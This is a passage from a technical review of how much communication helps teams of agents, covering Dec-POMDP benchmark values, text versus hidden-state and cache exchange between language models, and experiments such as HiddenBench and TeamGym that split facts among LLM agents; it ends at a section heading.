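The last column of the next table shows how much of the gap between silence and full pooling the partial sharing closes:

| Problem | Steps | No sharing | Partial sharing | Full sharing | Share of gap closed |
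|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 8 | 12.2 | 27.2 | 47.7 | 42% |
| Tiger | 10 | 15.2 | 34.7 | 60.5 | 43% |
| Fire-fighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 0% |
| Box-pushing | 5 | 107.7 | 109.1 | 109.1 | 100% |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 92% |

Al-Husseini and colleagues correctly describe the evacuation result as recovering about 96 per cent of the centralized value, but the silent team already gets 49 per cent in evacuation and nearly 99 per cent in box-pushing. The share of the gap between the silent and centralized values that contact closes is a better guide to what the contact adds.

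*Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) gives the same no-communication values for fire-fighting up to five steps and box-pushing up to four. The no-communication value for five-step box-pushing is less certain because Al-Husseini and colleagues report that the search ran out of memory.

### Why the tiger pair gains so much

Two agents that share what they hear can usually open a door as soon as both hear the same thing in one round of listening. This takes 1/0.745 = 1.34 rounds on average and loses the pair about 2.7 points. Opening the door then gains 17.9 points on average and restarts the game. The pair therefore gains about 15.2 points every 2.34 steps, or 6.5 per step. Over 20 steps, its best plan scores about 125 points on average.

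Silent agents do far worse. The best 20-step plan reported in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A* (2024) earns 29.1, although the search doesn't rule out a better one. A silent agent needs more evidence before opening a door, because its partner may have heard something different. And if one agent opens a door while the other listens, the listener keeps adding up evidence about a tiger that may have moved. An extra step can even lower the best silent value, which falls from 15.6 at nine steps to 15.2 at ten, because the agents have to act on the tenth step and every available action either loses reward or risks losing it.

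The gap is large in this game because each agent regularly learns something its partner doesn't know, that information changes what the partner should do, and the team does much worse when its agents act on different information. The other problems lack at least one of these features.

### Why firefighters and box-pushers gain so little

Full pooling reduces the firefighters' loss of about 7 points by only 0.09. They can do well without knowing much about the fires, since two firefighters at one house always put its fire out completely. According to *Incremental Clustering and Expansion*, the best silent plan for six steps starts by sending both to the middle house and is certain to extinguish every fire within the six steps. A mismatch also does little harm, because a firefighter who goes to the "wrong" house can still do some good there.

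Partial sharing adds nothing because the firefighters can talk only when they work on the same house, where the fire is certain to go out and neither learns anything new. They learn different things when they split up, as they do at the start of the best five-step plan without communication. They could meet later and exchange their earlier observations, but the computed values are no higher with this option.

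In box-pushing, communication adds only 1.4 points, even though the large reward requires both robots to push together. Each robot correctly sees what is in front of it and knows its partner's plan, so the main thing it can miss is a failed move by its partner, and moves fail 10 per cent of the time. A task that needs joint action doesn't necessarily need much communication if the partners can predict each other. The robots seem to need to communicate only on the marked squares, because communicating there adds as much as communicating everywhere.

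### Contact at the right place and time

In the evacuation problem, each craft knows whether it has arrived but not whether the other has. The aircraft's moves succeed 95 per cent of the time and the boat's 85 per cent. A joint pick-up earns 5 points and a joint delivery earns 12, but a craft that tries either alone loses 6. The sharing rule lets the two craft communicate when each most needs to know whether the other has arrived.

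The value of this contact depends on the deadline:

| Steps | No sharing | Partial sharing | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |
| 8 | 8.03 | 10.61 | 10.88 |

Pooling is worth almost nothing at six steps and more than 3 points at seven. The likely reason is that six steps are too few for a delivery, while seven are enough for a team that knows when both craft are in place. A silent team has to allow time for a late partner, so it needs the eighth step. (The eight-step value for partial sharing also comes from a search that ran out of memory.)

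The Mars benchmark is the cleanest test of where contact matters, because Al-Husseini and colleagues gave the same problem three different sharing rules. Two agents explore a two-by-two grid. Two of the squares need both agents to drill at the same time, and the other two need only one agent to take a sample. The entries show how much of the gap each rule closes:

| Where the agents can share | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
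|---|---|---|---|
| At or next to an undrilled drill site | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Along the right-hand side of the grid | 0% | 91% | 99.8% |
| At or next to an unsampled survey site | 53% | 0% | 0% |

At six steps, moving the contact points from the survey sites to the drill sites raises the recovery from zero to nearly complete. Drilling is the part of the task in which one agent has to know what the other is doing. But this pattern isn't general, since at four steps sharing at the survey sites closes half the gap and sharing along the right-hand side closes none of it.

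### Is 42 per cent the right figure for the tiger?

In the evacuation and Mars problems, agents can go to a place where contact is certain. The two agents in the tiger problem can't guarantee contact, and after a failed exchange they must either listen for another step or act on what each knows alone. This is why partial sharing falls well short of full pooling in the tiger problem.

It doesn't explain a recovery as low as 42 per cent. Suppose that the agents keep listening until an exchange succeeds and their two latest hearings agree, and then open the other door together. Each round ends this way with probability 0.75 × 0.745 = 0.559. If U_r is the expected reward with r steps left, then

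U_r = −2 + 0.559 × (17.9 + U_{r−2}) + 0.441 × U_{r−1}

with U₀ = 0 and U₁ = −2. Over eight steps this comes to 36.5, which closes 68 per cent of the gap. The best plan must do at least as well, yet Al-Husseini and colleagues print 27.2.

If both agents know whether each exchange succeeded, 42 per cent is too low for the sharing rule described in the appendix. Either the paper's program used a stricter rule, or the search missed better plans. The appendix's different figure for hearing accuracy does not explain the low result, because the benchmark's 0.85 reproduces the paper's fully pooled values at eight, nine and ten steps.

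### Two helicopters and one message

These benchmarks don't penalize messages. Pynadath and Tambe had earlier tested what happens when sending a message carries a penalty and the receiver might find out anyway. In their experiment, an escort helicopter and a transport helicopter cross enemy territory with a radar unit somewhere on the route. The escort can destroy the radar when it gets there, but the transport can't, so it flies low to avoid detection, at half its normal speed. Once the transport knows that the radar is gone, it can climb and speed up. The team earns a fixed reward for each step that each helicopter spends at the destination, so arriving earlier earns more.

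The only communication decision is whether the escort should report that it has destroyed the radar. The transport may see this for itself, with probability

λe^(−d(1 − λ))

where d is its distance from the radar and λ is a setting for observability. At λ = 0 the transport never sees the destruction, and at λ = 1 it always does. Pynadath and Tambe varied both λ and the price of the message from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 versions of the problem.

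They compared several rules for the escort. It could stay silent, or always report at once, as in a system that Jennings had built on joint intentions theory. It could also use STEAM, an earlier teamwork program by Tambe, which sends the report if

(chance that the partner misses the event) × (cost of a mismatch) > (price of the message)

STEAM needs a designer to set the cost of a mismatch, so they tried a low and a medium setting. Finally, a *locally optimal* rule worked out, at the moment the radar was destroyed, whether reporting it would raise the team's expected reward by more than the message cost. The table shows how far the other rules fell short of this one:

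| Escort's rule | Average shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Never report | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| Always report | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| STEAM, low mismatch cost | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium mismatch cost | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Silence and constant reporting do equally badly on average, but they do worst under opposite conditions. Constant reporting does worst when the penalty for sending a message is high and the transport can see well, since the team then takes the full penalty of 1 to tell the transport something it already knows. Silence does worst when the penalty is low and the transport sees little.

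STEAM mostly follows whichever of these two rules is better. Its weakness is that in any one version of the problem, it either always reports or never does. The locally optimal rule also depends on how far the transport still has to fly. Even a message with a large penalty can be worthwhile early in the journey, when the transport would otherwise fly a long way slowly. In many versions, this rule sometimes leaves the transport uninformed, so the team does better without the mutual belief that joint intentions theory requires.

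A search of all possible policies found an even better one. When observability is high, the escort waits one step after destroying the radar and watches how far the transport moves. It sends the message only if the transport is still flying slowly, which means the transport must have missed the radar's destruction. Nobody had programmed this behavior into the model. It raised the reward by only 0.011 on average and by at most 0.120, and the search took more than 150 minutes, compared with under 5 seconds for the locally optimal rule.

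The escort's pause would be useless to a team that pooled all its observations, because the escort would already know what the transport had seen. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* notes more generally that planning as if for a single controller can undervalue actions that tell agents what their partners know. A designer therefore can't simply give the controller's best plan to a team with a poorer channel.

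### How far these results reach

All these problems are tiny, with two agents and at most a few hundred distinct situations, apart from the helicopters' many possible positions. The benchmark runs last no more than ten steps. Even so, some searches ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. The designers also chose the rewards and the sharing rules, so we can't tell from the results whether real tasks are more often like the tiger problem or like fire-fighting.

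The planner is also given the exact probabilities and rewards, and in the benchmarks it computes both agents' policies together before the task begins. The figures therefore measure how much extra information helps agents that already share a plan designed to use every message perfectly. Agents that have to learn how their world works, or agree on a plan as they go, might gain much more from communicating, or they might gain less if they leave out important facts or misunderstand messages. In the benchmarks, a successful exchange always delivers the complete history, so these results can't show how much of the gap a written message would close.

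## How much a text message carries compared with raw data and internal states

Teams of language models usually exchange written messages rather than complete histories. The proof for free communication requires that a message can hold the sender's whole observation. Whether text can do this depends on whether the sender wants to report an observation, such as a document it has read, or the results of its own computation on that observation.

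### Forwarding what an agent has read

Many language-model agents observe only text, such as web pages, files and error messages. A sender can forward this text word for word, and ordinary software can copy it so that the model doesn't have to retype it. If the copy fits within the receiver's input limit, the receiver gets everything the sender observed, and the condition holds exactly. A sender that writes a summary instead may leave out something the receiver needs, even though the channel could have carried the full text. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) therefore separates whether a message format can carry the necessary facts from whether agents choose and use those facts well.

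Images are harder to send as text. An uncompressed photograph with a million pixels contains 24 million bits, at 24 bits per pixel. A program could write these out as about 1.4 million *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models read and write, but a model that read them would not see the picture. A description of a few hundred words would be readable but would leave out most of the detail. Agents with cameras therefore need a channel that carries images.

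A complete and readable report can still lead to worse decisions. Under the theorem, full reporting is safe only because the team can choose a new action policy to suit it, but a trained model usually keeps its existing policy. Dehghani, Lübke and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication*, tested this at a simulated road intersection with four receivers whose policies stayed fixed. The sender could split its observation into items and choose which to send to each receiver. Even when the link could carry every item, an exhaustive search found selections that led to better decisions than sending everything. But a sender can't easily tell which items to hold back, since the model that predicted their effects was right about whether an item would help or hurt in only 68 per cent of the cases that mattered.

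### What a token and a hidden state can hold

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Every layer produces a *hidden state*, which is a long list of numbers. From the last layer's hidden state, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one token and adds it to the text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, the sizes compare as follows:

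log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits per token

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits per hidden state

A token carries the full 17.2 bits only if all 150,000 possible tokens are equally likely. Readers can partly predict ordinary prose, so the real figure is lower. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives to text, acknowledges that a message can contain many tokens. But writing out one hidden state would take at least 3,800 tokens, and the model produces a new state at every layer for every token. Software would also have to load the numbers into the receiver's layers, because reading them as text would not put the receiver in the state they describe.

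Models also keep some of their intermediate results. At each layer, they store two lists of numbers for every token, called its key and its value, and use them to find and retrieve information from that token when processing later ones. These lists make up the *key-value cache*. A model with 36 layers that stores 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers per token at each layer needs about 1.2 million bits per token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 1.2 billion bits, while the prompt contains at most 17,200 bits.

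The extra billion bits add no information about the world, because the model computed the whole cache from the prompt. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, the same prompt always gives the same cache, so there can't be more distinct caches than prompts. A second copy of the model could rebuild the cache by reading the prompt.

Much of what a hidden state records may also be irrelevant to the receiver's decision. In the tiger game, a recording of the noise might take millions of bits, but the partner needs only one bit.

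Published estimates of a hidden state's capacity vary. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, cite a figure of about 40,000 bits. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove a lower bound on how much text it would take to express hidden states without loss, assuming that models represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. For Qwen3-8B, which has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, they calculate a ratio of 377 tokens to one hidden state. That figure corresponds to allowing each number only three possible values:

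4,096 × log₂ 3 / 17.2 ≈ 377

This comes to about 6,500 bits, a tenth of the storage size. The theorem measures how much a hidden state could express, which may be far more than a receiver can use.

Agents with the same model and unlimited computing power would therefore lose nothing by exchanging only their observations. Real agents may still gain from sharing internal states, because this saves the receiver from repeating the sender's work. A sender with different weights can also pass on knowledge from its own training. The proof covers neither benefit, since it assumes unlimited computation and a shared model of the world.

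### English, raw data and typed messages in a rescue team

Message length matters most on a slow link. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) simulates six agents searching a 32-by-32-cell disaster area for eight survivors. At each one-second step, an agent checks the 25 cells around it. It detects a survivor with probability 0.85 and raises a false alarm in an empty cell with probability 0.05. A coordinator combines the agents' reports and broadcasts the result. Each agent can transmit between 25 and 600 bits per step, depending on how much error protection it uses.

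An English status report takes about 1,480 bits, or 185 characters at eight bits each. A raw report takes 218 bits to give the sender's position and an eight-bit score for each of the 25 cells. A typed message has fields with fixed meanings, so it can give a survivor's cell or the sender's next destination in 18 bits, ten of which are enough to identify one cell out of 1,024.

The last column here divides the time saved, compared with reporting only confirmed survivors, by the total number of bits:

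| What the agents send | Bits per message | Steps to find everyone | Thousands of bits per mission | Steps saved per 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed survivors only | 18 | 189 | 0.2 | – |
| English report at every step | about 1,480 | 151 | 41.0 | 0.9 |
| Raw report at every step | 218 | 134 | 29.6 | 1.9 |
| Typed update at every step | 33, plus 5 per detection | 79 | 15.7 | 7.0 |
| Typed messages when worth sending | 18 or more | 73 | 12.1 | 9.6 |

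The team that used English took almost twice as long as the team that sent typed updates at every step, because its reports clogged the links. The whole team sent only enough bits per mission for about 28 English reports, and each report took at least eight steps to transmit. News of a confirmed survivor waited 33 steps on average, compared with about a fifth of a step with typed updates. Rezazadeh and colleagues call this comparison illustrative, because such long messages were bound to do worse on such a slow link.

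The typed update is a fairer benchmark than the last row, because in the last row the agents also chose when to send and how strongly to protect each message. Letting them choose did not significantly change the completion time, but it cut radio channel use by a factor of 3.4. On good links, agents that chose took about ten steps longer than agents that sent an update at every step. The raw report differs from the typed update in length, and it also leaves out where the sender is heading.

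A typed update lists every cell with a detection, so the receiver knows that the sender detected nothing in the other cells it checked. The update therefore contains the sender's whole observation in roughly 40 bits. English can express the same facts, so it also meets the theorem's condition if message length is ignored. On a wired link carrying a billion bits per second, either message would arrive within two microseconds, and nearly all the delay would come from writing it.

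The agents in this comparison were planning programs. In a small follow-up, language models chose the destinations of three of the six agents, but the team still communicated through typed messages. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well language models would have worked together in English.

### Sending internal states instead of text

Several groups have let language models exchange hidden states or caches directly. In *Cache-to-Cache*, by Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), two different models read the same question. In the text version, the sender writes a short analysis for the receiver. In the cache version, a small network converts the sender's cache to fit the receiver and blends it with the receiver's own cache. Training changes only this network, not the two models.

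Zou and colleagues' method, LatentMAS, builds teams from copies of a single model. Each agent feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input instead of picking a token. After up to 80 of these steps, it passes its cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes an answer. Zou and colleagues prove that an agent with this cache produces the same output as one that received the sender's output directly as input, so passing the cache saves the work of processing that input again.

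Interlat, the method from Du and colleagues, saves the hidden states a sender used to produce each token of a written plan and passes them to a receiver trained to interpret them. Du and colleagues also describe a related method, thought communication, in which a separate network infers "thoughts" from the agents' hidden states and adds them to the start of a receiver's input.

| | Cache-to-Cache | LatentMAS | Interlat |
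|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Receiver with 0.6 billion parameters, senders with 0.5 to 4 billion | Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 receivers with 0.5 to 8 billion |
| Same weights? | No | Yes | No, the receiver gets its own training |
| Tasks | Four multiple-choice tests | Nine tests in mathematics, science, common sense and code | Simulated household tasks, competition mathematics |
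| Training | The network that blends the caches | None | The receiver and an adapter |
| Computation matched to text? | No, 0.4 seconds against 1.6 in one timed pair | No, 71 to 84 per cent fewer output tokens | Roughly, since the sender still generates its whole plan |
| Average gain over text | 3.1 to 5.4 points | 2.8 and 4.6 per cent | 0.1 to 6.7 points on household tasks, −1.5 on mathematics |

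The gains over text are modest. Zou and colleagues report a larger figure of 14.6 per cent, but it compares their teams with a single model, and their percentages seem to be relative improvements. Across 24 comparisons of teams that work in sequence, their reported accuracies average only about 1.5 percentage points above those of the text teams.

Interlat's advantage over text depends heavily on the choice of text baseline. On familiar household tasks, a seven-billion-parameter receiver given hidden states succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time. When Du and colleagues gave written plans to a receiver trained on hidden states, it succeeded 64.3 per cent of the time. A receiver trained on written plans reached 67.1 per cent, which roughly halves the advantage. On unfamiliar tasks, the advantage over this receiver shrinks to half a point. In mathematics, written plans did better overall, although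 hidden states did slightly better on the hardest problems.

The Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS experiments test whether agents benefit from each other's computation. Every agent reads the question, so none of the gains come from pooling facts scattered among the agents.

### Did the receiver use the message?

A receiver might do better simply because of extra training or processing. Fu and colleagues checked this by putting the same model on both sides. Averaged over the four tests, the accuracies are:

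| Setting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0 |
| Receiver alone, after further training | 41.5 |
| Text from a different model | 42.6 |
| Cache from the same model | 46.4 |
| Cache from a different model | 48.0 |

A receiver connected to a copy of itself gets 86 per cent of the full gain from cache communication, and the second model adds only the remaining 1.5 points. The text pair also received no further training, so its deficit doesn't measure only what text leaves out.

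Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested LatentMAS by swapping messages. The receiver got either no message, the sender's message about the current problem, or a message of similar length that the sender had produced for another problem in the same test. Any effect that survives the swap can't come from content specific to the problem. The changes here are in percentage points, compared with no message:

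| Model and test | Total change | Part that survives the swap | Part due to the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

A message about the wrong problem would have produced more than half of the 15-point gain in the first row. The receiver may still learn from such a message what kind of problem to expect, or the message may change how the receiver tackles any problem. In the second row, the message is useful, but the total doesn't show this because receiving any cache from the sender hurts performance. The last two rows are based on only 100 and 60 problems, so the exact sizes of their effects are uncertain.

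Interlat does better on a similar test. Replacing the hidden states with ones from a different task lowered the seven-billion-parameter receiver's success on familiar tasks from 70.5 to 61.4 per cent, slightly below the 62.1 per cent it achieved without any message. The receiver was clearly sensitive to the content, but Du and colleagues had trained it to respond differently to matching and mismatched messages, so this doesn't show that an untrained receiver would be as sensitive.

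Bigger internal messages are not reliably better. Zhang and Emu cite work from 2026 in which compressed caches matched or beat full ones on several tests. Liu, who reviewed 18 methods available by July 2026, warns against ranking them by their published gains because the models, hardware and baselines differ too much.

Internal states also have practical drawbacks. Agents can exchange them only if their operators have access to the models' internals, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide. The cache for a 1,000-token prompt would take more than a second to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link, whereas the prompt itself would take about 17 microseconds. People can't read internal states without special tools, so Liu recommends text where humans need to oversee the agents or where different organizations' systems must work together.

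### What text still costs

Text can hold everything an agent has read, but it isn't free in the theorem's sense. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. If every agent reports to all the others, doubling the size of the team doubles the number of tokens written but more than quadruples the number read.

Writing also takes time because a model produces one token after another. In the pair that Fu and colleagues timed, the sender took 1.3 seconds to write 80 tokens, while the receiver read more than 300 in 0.03 seconds. At that pace, a 1,000-token report would take about 16 seconds to write. If the receiver has to act sooner, the report arrives too late, as in the two-step tiger game. Forwarding an existing document avoids this delay because the sender doesn't generate the text.

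Compressing internal messages can make them much faster to produce. Du and colleagues trained a sender to use only eight hidden states, which cut the time to produce a message from 9.2 seconds to 0.2. On familiar tasks, the success rate fell from 70.5 to 66.4 per cent, still higher than without communication. On unfamiliar tasks, it fell from 65.4 to 60.5 per cent, slightly below the receiver's 62.2 per cent without a message.

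A language model can also attend to only a limited number of tokens at once, its *context window*. If each of ten agents shares a 1,000-token report at every step, the reports fill a 200,000-token window after 20 steps. The agents must then drop or summarise something, so they no longer have the perfect recall that the proof assumes. The joint belief would be an adequate summary, but a prose summary may not preserve it. If each agent writes its own summary, their histories may also no longer match.

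## Experiments that split the facts among language-model agents

Several groups have tested how well agents pool facts through text messages by giving the same facts either to one model or in pieces to a team that can talk. The *communication gap* is the drop in success when the facts are split. Under the theorem on free communication, some joint policy would close this gap, but trained models don't necessarily follow it. The gap therefore measures how far real agents fall short of what their channel allows, and a large gap doesn't contradict the theorem.

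### Hidden profiles

Psychologists first ran such experiments on people. In 1985, Stasser and Titus studied groups whose members shared some facts and each held others privately. In a *hidden profile*, the shared facts favour a wrong choice, and only the full set points to the right one. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had the full set.

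Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted these tasks for language models. In one of them, four agents choose where to take refuge. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels ready, that East Town, through a tunnel, offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

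- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire blocks the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway. No private fact rules out either one by itself, so an agent may not see why its own fact is worth mentioning.

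On three such tasks, people and GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly this often (in per cent):

| | Facts split, before discussion | Facts split, after discussion | Everyone has all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Talking helped both, but it left a gap of 22 points for people and 50 for the models.

Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidates, and they kept the 57 that it solved at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time with one agent's share. The other eight came from human studies or from the researchers themselves. Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 per cent accuracy, while teams averaged 30.1 per cent after discussion.

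This gap of about 51 points is larger than it would be on ordinary tasks, because the selection excluded tasks in which the common facts help. A random guess among three options is right a third of the time, so if an agent using the common facts scores below 20 per cent, those facts must be misleading it.

The agents in the theorem know who observed what, but these agents were not told that their facts differed. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents about the difference raised their accuracy from 23 to 37 per cent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47 per cent. The experimenters also tried the full reporting that the theorem supports, by putting each agent's complete facts into its first message. This nearly closed the gap, with GPT-4.1 teams scoring 92.6 per cent on 18 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash teams scoring 98.2 per cent.

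How much the forced reports added is less certain. Li and colleagues give starting scores on those 18 tasks of 3.7 and 17.3 per cent for the two models, and 4.3 per cent for a third, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But the 18 tasks include the three original ones, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 66.7 per cent, so its average would be above 11 per cent even if it scored zero on the other 15. The starting scores probably come from a different set-up.

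Longer discussions did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 teams did best with 15 rounds, reaching 23 per cent accuracy, and fell to 13 per cent with 20. Teams of three gained 35 points from talking, while teams of seven gained almost nothing. But the larger teams were tested on only five tasks per size, and teams of six gained more than teams of five, so the trend with size is rough.

### Finding the facts that a decision needs

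Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, ran a similar comparison on real documents, including contracts, tax cases, company filings, medical records and computer code. They first had to identify the facts that each decision requires. Let S be a set of facts, Ω(S) all the possible problems consistent with them, and D*(q) the best decisions in problem q. The facts are sufficient if at least one decision is best in every one of those problems:

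⋂ D*(q) ≠ ∅, taken over all q in Ω(S)

Park and colleagues call the facts *pivotal* if they are sufficient together but not when any one is missing. The four private facts in the refuge task roughly fit this definition. Without the news about the dam, for example, the bridge might be safe as far as the agents know.

Nobody can list every possible problem, so Park and colleagues approximate the definition in four steps:

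1. They take a question from an existing collection and a reference answer to it.
2. They use the collection's annotations, and the reasoning behind the answer, to mark the sentences, paragraphs, tables or blocks of code that support it.
3. They check that these passages together support the answer.
4. They remove one passage at a time and keep it only if its absence leaves the answer unsupported or in doubt.

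A language model judged whether a passage was necessary when the reasoning didn't settle it. GPT-5.4, which had not helped to build the problems, later rechecked 134 removals in two of the collections and agreed that the missing fact was necessary in 129. The method is less strict for code repair, because many patches can fix the same fault. In those problems, a "fact" is a bundle of code and program output that describes one behaviour the repair needs.

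### How large the gap is

TeamGym compares three conditions. In the first, one model receives all the pivotal facts. In the second, each member of a team receives one fact, and a coordinator chooses who speaks, asks the questions and makes the decision after 15 replies. In the third, the same team has to find its facts in source material. Eight models worked on 341 problems from 12 collections. These are their average success rates, in per cent:

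| Material | One model, all facts | Team, facts split | Team, facts in source material | Communication gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 90.4 | 72.5 | 62.9 | 17.9 |
| Merger agreements | 88.3 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 20.4 |
| Regulations | 88.9 | 47.9 | 18.1 | 41.0 |
| Enforcement cases | 57.9 | 45.5 | 8.0 | 12.4 |
| Lawsuits | 62.5 | 30.2 | 20.2 | 32.3 |
| Tax calculations | 63.6 | 37.2 | 8.1 | 26.4 |
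| Claims about company filings | 59.2 | 25.4 | 17.1 | 33.8 |
| Long financial reports | 62.5 | 46.6 | 22.9 | 15.9 |
| Medical records | 79.3 | 44.8 | 12.5 | 34.5 |
| Biomedical papers | 49.4 | 30.8 | 6.9 | 18.6 |
| Questions about code | 49.2 | 34.8 | 8.2 | 14.4 |
| Code repair | 9.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| Average | 63.4 | 40.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |

Splitting the facts among agents lowers scores by 22.9 percentage points on average, and requiring the agents to find the facts lowers scores by a further 19.9 points. The small gap for code repair is weak evidence about the effect of splitting the facts, because every model except GPT-5.5 failed all the repairs even when it had all the facts.

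Part of the gap comes from formatting errors rather than from what the agents told each other. On the legal tasks, 280 runs failed because a model's reply did not follow the required format, and the two Claude models produced 254 of these failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 97 per cent of the merger problems alone but 3 per cent as a team, probably because of such errors. Counting only runs that ended in a readable decision reduces the legal gap from 25.5 points to 20.5. Leaving both Claude models out of all 12 collections lowers the overall average gap from 22.9 points to about 20.

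### Who speaks, and how much

The 22.9-point figure applies to teams with a coordinator that picks the speaker. Park and colleagues also tried four other arrangements: a fixed rotation, each speaker choosing the next, everyone replying at once, and the coordinator putting one question to everybody. No arrangement was best in every case. On the legal tasks, letting speakers choose who went next scored 3.9 points higher than simultaneous replies when the whole team knew one of the facts from the start, but 9.8 points lower when the team included an extra agent with no fact.

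In a separate test on finance problems, two Qwen3 models scored 80.5 per cent with a rotation and 62.7 per cent with a coordinator. The gap widened when one agent held all the facts but one, with scores of 67.8 and 36.4 per cent. The coordinator's questions were often too narrow to draw out everything the agent with most of the facts knew. Replacing them with a simple invitation to speak raised the coordinated team's success from 37 to 64 per cent in a rerun.

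The absolute levels in that test warrant caution. In the main comparison, the two models solved only about 7 per cent of the finance problems with the same kind of coordinator and similar source material, so the two experiments must differ in something that matters more than speaking order.

Extra messages can also make a team perform worse, which could not happen if the team had the best joint policy. On the tax problems, Park and colleagues gave all the necessary facts to two agents and let all the agents reply at once. Success fell from 70 to 23 per cent when the agents with no facts received source material to comment on. When the researchers deleted those agents' messages and reran the final decision, success returned to 69 per cent.

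The experiment closest to a direct test of bandwidth limited message length. GPT-5.5 agents read source material and sent one message per team member before the coordinator decided. Raising the limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased success from 55 to 79 per cent, and raising it to 256 brought no further gain. Nearly all of the improvement came from lawsuits, where success rose from 38 to 79 per cent, while on contracts it rose only from 76 to 78 per cent.

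The facts average 69 tokens for lawsuits and 116 for contracts, so a 32-token message usually can't quote one in full. But the contract problems offer a list of answers and need only two facts on average, while the lawsuit problems need a written answer and about ten facts. A short message may be enough to pick out an option from a list. Qwen3-32B did not consistently benefit from longer messages, so message length was probably not its main constraint.

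### What the single model receives

In TeamGym's second condition, the agents observe only the pivotal facts, so a single model with all of those facts is the right benchmark. If the agents have to search documents, the matching controller would have to read all the documents too. The single model in the headline comparison doesn't do this, because it is given a few short passages that someone has already found.

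Park and colleagues also tried giving one model all the source material, except in code repair. Of the 2,632 inputs, 460 were too long for the model's context window. For questions about code, the material was too long for every Gemma and Qwen model in 30 of the 32 problems, and too long for GPT-5.5 in 11.

Where the material fitted, the single model did not always outperform the team. GPT-5.5 solved 89 per cent of the problems on regulations alone and 56 per cent as a team, but on long financial reports it solved 73 per cent alone and 90 per cent as a team. Formatting may explain part of the team's advantage in finance, since GPT-5.5 alone failed to give a usable answer to 18 of the 60 problems, and each counted as a failure. Even a real advantage for the team would be consistent with the theorem, which assumes a controller with unlimited computing power.

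HiddenBench's tasks contain so few facts that length is not a problem. Its single agents still benefit because someone else has selected the facts for them, so nearly every fact they receive is relevant to the choice.

### What training changed

Park and colleagues also trained teams by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a higher score more likely. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. GPT-5.5 scored only the final decision. In one run, they trained the coordinator and the other agents together. Another run had no coordinator, and each speaker either chose the next speaker or ended the discussion and decided.

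| Team | Problems | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With coordinator | 36 on contracts, used to choose the final version | 12.0 | 22.4 |
| With coordinator | 26 on merger agreements, not used in training | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Without coordinator | 39 on claims about filings, used to choose the final version | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Without coordinator | 40 on financial reports, with larger teams than in training | 33.5 | 41.1 |

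The teams learned to hear from more of their members, although the score did not directly reward this. The coordinator questioned every agent in 81 per cent of the contract problems before training and in all of them after it. The trained coordinator also questioned every agent in all the merger problems, where the score hardly changed. In the teams without a coordinator, the share of agents that spoke on the held-out financial reports rose from 64 to 90 per cent.

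To see whether training had improved the discussion or the final decision, Park and colleagues had the trained and untrained versions decide from each other's discussions. On problems that both versions had completed, the trained agents' discussions raised the score by 7 points whichever version decided, while the trained decider made no clear difference. On the held-out reports, though, GPT-5.5 did no better when it decided from the trained agents' discussions than from the untrained agents' discussions. Some of the gain on those reports may come from teams reaching a decision more often.

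Each experiment was a single training run, and the scores are for teams only. Measuring how much of the communication gap the training closed would also require the trained model's score when a single agent has all the facts.

### Tasks graded by how much agents must exchange

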